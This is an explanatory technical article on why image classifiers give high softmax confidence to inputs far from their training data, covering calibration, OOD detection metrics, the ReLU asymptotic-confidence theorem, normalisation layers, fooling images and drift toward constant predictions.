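# Overconfidence of classifiers on inputs far from their training data, and the effect of input representation

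## What does a classifier's confidence tell us?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. The network also returns a probability for the class it chooses, and people who deploy such systems would like to act on this number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a diagnosis network that passes low-probability cases to a doctor and a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera network returns a low probability.

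Both uses fail when the probability is close to 1 for a picture unlike anything in the training data, which does happen. Such a picture is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it doesn't come from the training distribution, the source the training examples were drawn from.

### From pixels to a probability

A computer stores a colour photograph 32 pixels on a side as a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. The space of all such lists is called pixel space. The network passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The numbers in the hidden layers are called the picture's features, though the word usually means only those in the last hidden layer. Some systems first run the picture through a separately trained encoder, which compresses it into a short vector called a latent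 code. Pixels, features and latent codes are all representations of the same picture.

From the features, the network's final layer computes one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the logits are 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The network's confidence is the largest probability, 84.4%.

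Softmax responds only to the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 give the top class the same 84.4% confidence as logits of 4, 2 and 1, so the probabilities don't show whether every class had a strongly negative score. Softmax is also steep, so doubling the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence to 98.0% without changing the ranking of the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed the frequency of very confident outputs to the fast-growing exponential in softmax.

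### What training constrains

The usual training objective is cross-entropy, which for one labelled example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the picture above is a cat, the loss is −ln 0.844 = 0.17; if it is a horse, the loss is 3.17. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the examples.

There is a good theoretical reason to use this objective. Guo and colleagues note that the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the network's probabilities equal the true probabilities of each label given the input. But that expectation is taken over the training distribution, so regions of pixel space where that distribution has no probability don't affect the loss. Two networks can therefore agree on every digit, disagree completely on shoes, and have the same expected loss. Google PAIR's interactive essay *From Confidently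 Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023) describes this as a general lack of constraints on predictions away from the training data. The outputs there still aren't arbitrary, because they depend on weights learned from the training examples.

Guo and colleagues observe that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident on them. In the cat example, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02.

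A network trained only on the digits 0 to 9 has ten outputs, and softmax makes them add up to one, so at least one digit must get 10% or more, even when the input is a shoe. The closest the network can come to marking an image as unrecognised is to give every digit 10%, and training on digits never rewards that output. The Google PAIR essay illustrates the problem with a shoe that is classified as a "2" with 100% confidence.

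### Calibration and its limits

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Formally, the probability that a prediction is correct, given confidence p, should equal p for every p.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. If one bin holds 600 predictions with 95% mean confidence and 91% accuracy, and another holds 400 with 70% mean confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.064. A useless model can easily have a low error. For example, a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues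 (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident even on ordinary test images. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number T, chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, logits of 8, 4 and 2 become 4, 2 and 1, and the top class's probability falls from 98.0% to 84.4%. The method works well on data like the training data, and Guo and colleagues said they assumed that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

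Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens without that assumption by applying 16 kinds of distortion, at five strengths each, to images from two standard collections. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low under mild distortion, but the error grew markedly as the distortion got stronger.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent image models, unlike older networks, are *under*confident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. Corrupting the images raised confidence relative to accuracy, as it does in older networks, but in the recent models this partly cancelled the initial underconfidence, so their calibration improved. Correcting the underconfidence beforehand removes this offsetting effect. For EVA, another recent model, temperature scaling made calibration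 error at the highest level of corruption 0.034 higher than it was with no correction. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, several of them medical, and found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

A digit classifier can't be calibrated on images of shoes. No digit is the right answer, so its accuracy is zero, but its confidence is the highest of ten softmax probabilities that sum to 1, so it is always at least 10%.

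### Kinds of unfamiliar input

In covariate shift, a familiar object appears under changed conditions, such as a dog in a blurry photograph or a chest X-ray from a new scanner. The correct label is still on the classifier's list, and the classifier should find it, with confidence that falls as accuracy falls. Semantic shift occurs when the input belongs to a new class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives an airplane. Every available answer is wrong, so it would be better to refuse. The classifier should also refuse meaningless input, such as random noise, for which adding classes would not provide a correct label. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, made such input by shuffling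 the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, and then smoothing the result.

Papers disagree on whether a distorted picture of a known class counts as OOD. Ovadia and colleagues count it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, do not, because a blurry dog is still a dog and a classifier ought to recognise it. A detector that reacts to blur can therefore look good under one convention and bad under the other. When Zhang and colleagues required detectors to accept distorted pictures of known classes while rejecting pictures of new classes, all current approaches had serious trouble.

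OOD inputs also vary in how much they resemble the training data, from *near* (similar) to *far* (dissimilar). For a classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, Zhang and colleagues put photographs of other objects in the near group, and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near sets as having only new classes, and far sets as having both new classes and a different look. ImageNet's thousand varied classes make it hard to sort OOD datasets by content, so Zhang and colleagues instead used *near* for datasets that were hard for existing detectors and *far* for those that were easy.

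How far an input is from the training data depends on the space in which distance is measured, and papers don't always use the same one. Hein and colleagues move away from the data in pixel space by multiplying all pixel values by an ever larger factor, until the result is no longer a valid image. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explicitly depart from this and use "far" for unfamiliar image datasets whose pixel values stay within the normal range. Images of a house number and a frog differ entirely in content, but their pixel values lie within the same bounds. The distance between them may be different again when measured on features or latent codes.

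### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

A classifier's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data one adds, because the input does not determine the label. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. More examples would only confirm that people who draw this shape mean 1 about half the time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. Their example is an item of clothing, such as a shoe, given to a digit classifier. This example is slightly awkward, because the added data would have to include shoes, and more digits wouldn't help.

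Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, add that aleatoric uncertainty only has meaning for inputs that the training distribution can produce, because it describes how labels vary among examples of a given input. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention that depends on the kind of model and the features available to it. For example, a digit that is ambiguous at low resolution might be an obvious 7 in a sharper scan.

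A single confidence value cannot separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. An output of 50% for 1 and 50% for 7 may reflect a digit that is really ambiguous, or it may be what the network happens to return for a shoe. Li and colleagues add that low confidence reflects doubt about which known label fits, which is different from doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane a cat with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. One way to look for missing knowledge is to train several networks and compare their answers, using the entropy (spread) of their predictions.

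### Measuring detection

In most experiments on unfamiliar inputs, researchers train a classifier on one image dataset, run it on held-out images from that dataset and on images from other datasets, and check whether an uncertainty score is higher for the latter. The simplest score is low confidence, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. These experiments often use the same few datasets.

| Dataset | Contents |
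|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits; 60,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags, in the same format as MNIST |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format and size, with 100 classes |
| SVHN | Colour photographs of house numbers |
| Textures, Places365 | Surface patterns; scenery |
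| ImageNet | 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes |

When CIFAR-10 is the familiar data, researchers usually use CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet as near OOD sets, and MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 as far ones. Papers such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still use this grouping. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 images from Places365 because their content overlapped with the familiar classes.

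Two numbers summarise the outcome. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Imagine 20 familiar images and 10 OOD images with these confidences:

| | Familiar images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and number of images | 99%: 12; 80%: 7; 40%: 1 | 90%: 3; 60%: 5; 30%: 2 |

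Pairing each of the 20 familiar images with each of the 10 OOD images gives 200 pairs. Each of the three OOD images at 90% confidence scores below 12 familiar images, each of the five at 60% scores below 19, and each of the two at 30% scores below all 20. That makes 36 + 95 + 40 = 171 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 171/200, or 0.855.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) measures performance at one cut-off. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), it is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when the cut-off accepts 95% of familiar inputs. In the example, accepting every image at 80% or above keeps 19 of the 20 familiar images but also accepts 3 of the 10 OOD images, so FPR95 is 30%. Zhang and colleagues instead count OOD inputs as the positives. The cut-off must flag at least 95% of the OOD images, which here means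 all ten, and it also wrongly flags the 8 familiar images at 80% or below, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 40%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

*AOE* (2026) reports results for plain softmax confidence on the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. AUROC is 0.88 on near OOD sets and 0.91 on far ones, but FPR95 is still 48% and 32%, respectively. By that benchmark's convention, a cut-off that catches 95% of the near OOD images would also reject almost half of the familiar ones.

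AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the confidences are badly wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise, yet its AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.90 because its confidence on real digits was usually even higher.

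## Why can a network grow more certain as an input moves away from its training data?

The training loss does not constrain a network's outputs far from the data. Even so, Hein and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, a very common kind, confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The proof is short and uses only the shape of the function the network computes.

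### Regions where the network is linear

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, then outputs max(0, sum). The unit is off when it outputs zero and on when it passes the sum through unchanged. If we fix which units are on and which are off, every layer becomes a linear map plus an offset, and a stack of such maps is again a linear map plus an offset. The logits are then

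z(x) = Vx + a

where x is the list of pixel values, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a holds one offset per class.

V and a change only when some unit switches on or off. The inputs that share an on/off pattern make up a linear region. Each unit restricts the region to one side of a flat boundary. The region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on/off patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be enormous.

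Convolutional layers, residual and skip connections, average pooling and max pooling all preserve this structure. So does leaky ReLU, a variant that passes on a small fraction of each negative sum. The theorem therefore covers many standard convolutional image classifiers as well as simple fully connected networks.

### The proof

As the factor α grows from zero, the points αx trace a ray that starts at the origin (an all-black image) and passes through x. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray can't leave a region and return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

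In that last region, write v_k for the row of V that belongs to class k, and let k be the class for which v_k·x is largest. Its lead over another class l is

z_k − z_l = α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays fixed. In terms of these gaps, the confidence is

p_k = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_k − z_l)))

with the sum running over all the other classes. Every gap grows without limit, so every exponential shrinks to zero and p_k tends to 1.

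*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) proves the converse, that confidence can tend to 1 along a ray only if the winning logit's lead over every other logit grows without limit. This condition is useful for judging other kinds of network.

The theorem's one condition is that no region's matrix V contains two identical rows. If two classes had identical rows, their logits would differ by a constant throughout the region, so the gap between them would not grow as the input moved farther away. When the rows are distinct, two classes can tie for the largest v_k·x only if x lies on a flat surface of lower dimension, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input.

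Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. This seems right, because the rows come from sums and products of thousands of trained weights. An exact match would be a coincidence, except where a whole layer switches off and the input no longer affects the logits. Even then, the theorem fails only for rays that end in a region where rows match. Hein and colleagues add that nobody knows how to enforce identical rows during training, which would be one way to avoid the result.

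### An example with one input

Consider a network with a single input x, two classes A and B, and two hidden units, and suppose the logit of A minus the logit of B is

gap(x) = 2·relu(x) − 1.5·relu(x − 2)

where relu(x) means max(0, x). The line has three regions. Below 0 both units are off and the gap is 0. Between 0 and 2 the gap is 2x. Above 2 the second unit partly cancels the first, leaving a gap of 0.5x + 3. With two classes, the confidence in A is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), which gives 0.88 at x = 1, 0.989 at x = 3 and 0.9999 at x = 12. If all the training data lay between 0 and 2, the network would be more certain at 12 than at any point it was trained on, even though the gap grows only a quarter as fast out there.

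To the left of 0, confidence stays at 50% however far the input moves. The two classes have the same slope there, so their rows are identical, which is the exception in the theorem.

The theorem only describes confidence far enough along a ray, so confidence doesn't have to rise the whole way, either. With 2.5 in place of 1.5, the gap beyond x = 2 shrinks by 0.5 per unit. Confidence falls to 50% at x = 10, where the prediction switches to class B, then rises to 99.99% at x = 28.

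Temperature scaling divides every gap by the temperature T. A gap that grows without limit still does so after the division, only more slowly. For the original example:

| x | Gap | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 2 | Confidence, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.989 | 0.905 | 0.611 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.989 | 0.711 |
| 30 | 18 | above 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.858 |
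| 174 | 90 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

A temperature of 2 moves the point where confidence reaches 99.99% from 12 to 30, and a temperature of 10 moves it to 174, but no finite temperature removes it. Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold also fails, because confidence exceeds any threshold below 1 once the input is far enough from the training data.

Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques that operate on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs. This is correct for any technique that relies on a confidence threshold, but a little too strong if "output" includes the logits, because a check for logit gaps much larger than any in the training data would catch them. Averaging over many plausible settings of the weights changes the limit that confidence approaches. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*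 (2020) gives the two-class limit as a constant below 1, though not necessarily 50%.

### Networks whose confidence falls to 1/K

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) calls 1/K, for K classes, the desirable limit, because the classifier has never seen any data in those regions. Hein and colleagues proved that an older design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, has this limit. Its units each respond to the distance between the input and one training example x_l:

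z_k(x) = Σ w_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here the sum runs over the training examples, w_kl is the weight of example l for class k, and γ sets how quickly a unit's response fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every response is close to zero, so every logit is too, and softmax gives each class nearly the same probability.

The theorem also says how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from the input to the nearest training example. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest such total. Every class probability then lies within ε of 1/K once

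r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every class gets a probability between 9% and 11% at any distance beyond 2.64. Weights a hundred times larger would increase that distance only to 3.40, because the exponential decay quickly outweighs them.

An RBF network and a ReLU network can share the same softmax, loss and training data, but their hidden units behave differently far from that data. An RBF unit's response falls toward zero in every direction, whereas an active ReLU unit's output keeps growing as the input moves further into the side of the boundary where the unit is active. Hein and colleagues called getting a guarantee like the RBF one for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

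### Scaling up noise

Hein and colleagues measured how far an input must move before a normally trained classifier becomes nearly certain. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a residual network for the other datasets. They generated images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor, starting from 1, at which the network reached 99.9% confidence. They always found one. The table gives the median factor over 10,000 trials. Its last column shows how often confidence remained above 95% after they projected the scaled image back into the valid range of pixel values.

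| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% after return to valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

These factors are small, considering that the theorem concerns behavior at infinity. This is partly because softmax is steep. If nine classes have equal logits, the top class needs a logit only about 9.1 higher than theirs to reach 99.9% confidence.

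Rashid and colleagues went much further out, multiplying noise by 10,000. With a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar images, standard networks accepted 99.4% of the scaled noise as familiar when trained on SVHN, and 100% when trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The AUROC for the MNIST network was 0.011, far worse than guessing, because the network gave nearly every noise image higher confidence than nearly every digit. Moving the noise 10,000 units in a random direction, instead of scaling it, still gave acceptance rates above 90% on all five datasets, so the effect isn't limited to inputs scaled away from the origin.

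### Does the theorem apply to images?

As Hein and colleagues note, the theorem does not directly apply to images, because valid pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The ray leaves the set of valid images once its brightest pixel exceeds 1. Uniform noise already contains values close to 1, so multiplying it by almost any factor above 1 takes it outside that range.

The projected images in the table lie inside the valid range, and the networks were still confident about nearly all of them. However, at SVHN's median scaling factor of 28.1, any value above 0.036 ends up above 1, and projection sets it back to 1. This happens to about 96% of the values, which leaves an almost blank white image. The result shows that scaling and projecting images can produce valid inputs with overconfident predictions. It doesn't show that the limit causes the overconfidence, because inputs in a bounded range can't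 approach infinity.

Whether the mechanism matters for photographs depends on how far from the training data the steady growth begins. Having finitely many regions guarantees only that it begins at some distance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it can begin just outside the training range. They trained fully connected ReLU networks to fit mathematical functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, along directions from the origin. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. For infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with squared error, they also proved that the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks like 1/t at distance t. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and use a different loss, so these results for regression networks may not carry over to them.

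Other experiments, on inputs with very many dimensions, found the opposite. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) cites work by Katie Kang and colleagues in which networks tended to drift towards a constant prediction, the one that minimises error on the training set. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that constant would be 10% for each class. Both findings can be true of the same network, because its confidence may fall at first as an input becomes unfamiliar and rise towards 1 only much further out, as in the one-dimensional example with 2.5.

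The theorem therefore shows that a ReLU network is not guaranteed to become uncertain far from its training data. But we can't use it to predict how confident a digit classifier will be when shown a picture of a shoe, which has to be measured on real images.

### Smooth activations

Many newer networks replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU or Swish. These networks have no linear regions, so the proof above does not directly apply to them. Its conclusion still largely holds, because the smooth functions differ from ReLU mainly near zero. For example, GELU maps 3 to 2.996 and −3 to −0.004, while ReLU maps them to 3 and 0.

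Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved layer by layer that a ReLU network approaches a linear function along any ray. The proof depends only on how the activation behaves for very large positive and negative inputs, and they note that it therefore also applies to Swish and almost all other ReLU variants. Ziomek and colleagues show that GELU behaves the same way for large inputs. If a classifier's logits approach straight lines and one has a larger slope than all the others, the gap between it and the others grows without limit and confidence again tends to 1.

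The older activations tanh and sigmoid level off instead. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the output of a tanh network approaches a constant along each ray, and that the constant depends on the ray's direction. For networks with one input and one output, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) show in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that the distance to the constant shrinks exponentially outside the training interval.

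Bounded logits keep confidence from climbing all the way to 1, but it can still level off at a high value. If the final layer takes 100 tanh units as input and the weights of two classes differ by 0.2 on each, the gap between their logits can reach 20, and confidence would then level off at 99.9999998%. For confidence to be low, the gaps between logits have to shrink toward zero, as they do in an RBF network.

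### Normalisation layers and transformers

For each input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, which removes most of the effect of scaling. Rashid and colleagues point out that the layers after it, including the logits, stay bounded, so confidence can't become arbitrarily high. Batch normalisation normally shifts and scales values at test time by constants stored during training, so a far-away input can still produce logits of any size.

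Ziomek and colleagues studied the effect of training, using a theory of infinitely wide networks fitted with squared error. They proved that, without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit. Including one layer-normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the prediction, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite bound for any training set. In small experiments on networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, the predictions of ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend they had at the edge of the data, while those of networks with layer normalisation soon flattened out.

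With layer normalisation, any one trained network has a finite bound on its outputs, but the size of that bound depends on training. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that, for any given limit, some of the weight settings that fit the training data equally well produce outputs that exceed it.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't cover transformers, which many recent image classifiers use, because they aren't piecewise linear. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them through an operation called attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, stress that on unbounded inputs there is no fixed limit on how fast the output of standard attention can change as its input changes.

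Whether a transformer's logits stay bounded depends on the position of its normalisation layers. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, analysed the common design in which each block normalises its input, computes an update and adds the update to the original, unnormalised values. These additions carry a very large input through the whole network, despite the normalisation inside each block. Many transformers also normalise again just before the output layer, and Naim and colleagues proved that this final step bounds the prediction for every input.

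Transformers trained to predict the values of polynomials from a few worked examples showed this effect. Beyond the training range, their predictions stopped following the polynomial and settled at fixed values. In an otherwise identical model trained without the final normalisation, predictions were no longer bounded, but the model still made large errors on polynomials with larger coefficients than those in training.

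These were regression models, and a bound on a regression output gives only a loose bound on a classifier's confidence. Without its learned scale and offset, layer normalisation turns 400 features into a vector of length at most √400 = 20. If the difference between two classes' weight vectors has length 1, the gap between their logits can reach 20. Final layer normalisation therefore prevents a vision transformer's confidence from tending to 1 as the input moves away from the training data, but the confidence can still be too close to 1 to distinguish from it in practice.

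## How confident are image classifiers on unfamiliar images?

Some researchers have found that classifiers usually become less confident as images become less familiar, but others have produced unrecognisable images that a classifier labels with near-certainty. Much of the difference comes from how the images were chosen, because researchers who search for images that produce high confidence find ones that an ordinary dataset rarely contains.

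### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such a search with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm randomly changes images in a population and keeps a changed image if the network gives it a higher probability for some class than it gave any earlier image. It does not select for images that look like the class to a person. They mainly tested LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, and AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012.

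Some runs started from random noise and changed pixels independently, which produces images that look like television static. Others computed each pixel's colour from its position with a small evolving formula, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated shapes. By 200 generations, both methods had produced images that looked nothing like digits but that LeNet classified as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%.

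AlexNet was much harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although static images for 45 classes reached 99% confidence. The median for patterned images was 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural images.

Many of the patterned images contain a feature typical of the class. The baseball image has red stitching on a white background, and the starfish image has the blue of water and the orange of the animal. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted some copies of a repeated shape, confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. They took this as a sign that networks learn local features more than an object's overall structure.

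The images also transfer between networks. Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 64% of the images evolved on one network got the same label from the other, and 6% got at least 99% confidence from both. For digit networks, the shares were 46% and 27%. When they searched for images that raised the average confidence of three ImageNet networks with different architectures, that average still reached 90% for 231 classes.

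Adding the fooling images to the training set as an extra class helped AlexNet but not LeNet. After 15 rounds of retraining and searching for new fooling images, LeNet's median confidence was still 99.15%. For AlexNet, one round cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

Their leading explanation for fooling images is that a classifier only has to separate the classes from one another. The region of pixel space it labels "lion" can be far larger than the part that pictures of lions occupy, so an image can lie deep inside that region without being near any picture of a lion. The search proves that such images exist, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are, because it discards every image that fails to raise confidence.

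### Average confidence without a search

Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of normally trained networks on unoptimised images, which were either taken from other datasets or made of smoothed noise. For comparison, they also made optimised noise by changing each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) made similar measurements on their own networks in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*. In the table, "2018" marks the results of Hein and colleagues and "2026" marks those of Tang and colleagues.

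| Trained on | Tested on | Confidence, 2018 | AUROC, 2018 | Confidence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST test images | 99.1% | – | 99.5% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 0.883 | 82.2% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 65.4% | 0.972 | 58.8% |
| MNIST | Noise | 46.3% | 0.998 | 11.0% |
| MNIST | Optimised noise | 100.0% | 0.031 | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | – | 98.0% |
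| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 0.856 | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 80.0% | 0.850 | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 0.827 | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimised noise | 100.0% | 0.035 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 test images | 75.1% | – | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 57.0% | 0.710 | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 61.4% | 0.672 | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Optimised noise | 100.0% | 0.000 | 86.5% |

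In the 2018 results, each network's average confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on its own test images for every set that had not been optimised to raise confidence, but it was still far too high. The CIFAR-10 network, which sorts animals and vehicles, averaged 80% confidence on house numbers. When noise was optimised to raise confidence, the network was usually more confident on the noise than on its test images, and the AUROC for separating the two by confidence fell to 0.035.

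Hendrycks and Gimpel had also found that the probabilities were poor but ranked inputs usefully. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting them, compared with 80% confidence on the CIFAR-10 test images it misclassified. They concluded that the largest softmax probability is misleading on its own, but often good enough to pick out errors and unfamiliar inputs. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had been more guarded, concluding that rejecting inputs with a low softmax probability helps somewhat with unknown classes but does not solve the problem of fooling images.

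Confidence doesn't reliably fall as images look less like the training data. Hein and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network was more confident on smoothed noise than on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble its training images much more closely. Tang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network was more confident on noise than on its test set.

Confidence on noise also varies a lot between networks. Digit classifiers had average confidence of 11% and 46% in the table, but 91% in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, which used a fully connected network and plain Gaussian noise. A single confidence figure for noise therefore means little without details of the network and the noise.

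### Drift towards a constant prediction

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) proposed this drift as a general rule for high-dimensional inputs, with predictions tending to move closer to the best constant prediction as inputs become less familiar. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, which is 10% for every class on CIFAR-10.

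They tested the rule on eight datasets, with shifts such as noise added to photographs, drawings in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a set of images was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The average score ranged from 0.5, when the two sets were indistinguishable, to 1, when the classifier separated them perfectly. As this score rose, the tested models' predictions moved closer to the best constant. The trend held for convolutional networks and a transformer that classified text.

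When all classes are equally common, the simpler explanation that logits shrink toward zero would also fit, because zero logits give every class the same probability. Kang and colleagues therefore included networks that predict a number, such as a person's age, along with a variance that expresses uncertainty. The predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, as their rule implies, whereas it would have fallen if the outputs were merely shrinking.

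In the proposed mechanism, each layer of a trained network responds strongly to only a few directions in its input space. Familiar images produce features that lie largely along those directions, and the features of unfamiliar images lie along them less. Suppose a final layer receives five features, and its logits for classes A, B and C are the first feature, the second feature and zero. A familiar image with features (6, 1, 0, 0, 0) gets logits of 6, 1 and 0, and 99.1% confidence. An unfamiliar image with features (1, 1, 5, 3, 1) has a feature vector of the same length, but most of it lies in directions that don't affect the logits. Its logits are 1, 1 and 0, and its confidence is 42%.

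In a deep network, this loss of signal can occur at successive layers, so less and less of the input's signal reaches the output. The output then depends mainly on the bias terms, which are offsets that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if all the features at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant prediction.

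They also measured the earlier steps of the mechanism. As they rotated digits further or added more noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, the weighted features in later layers shrank, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay along the directions that mattered to the next layer. The trends were similar in a larger ImageNet network, and in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

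Their theory covers the simplified case of deep ReLU networks with two classes and no bias terms, except at the output in one result. In very deep and wide networks of this kind, training favours layers that respond almost entirely to a single direction, so an input with little component along that direction at any layer produces a small output. The output bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the best constant if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

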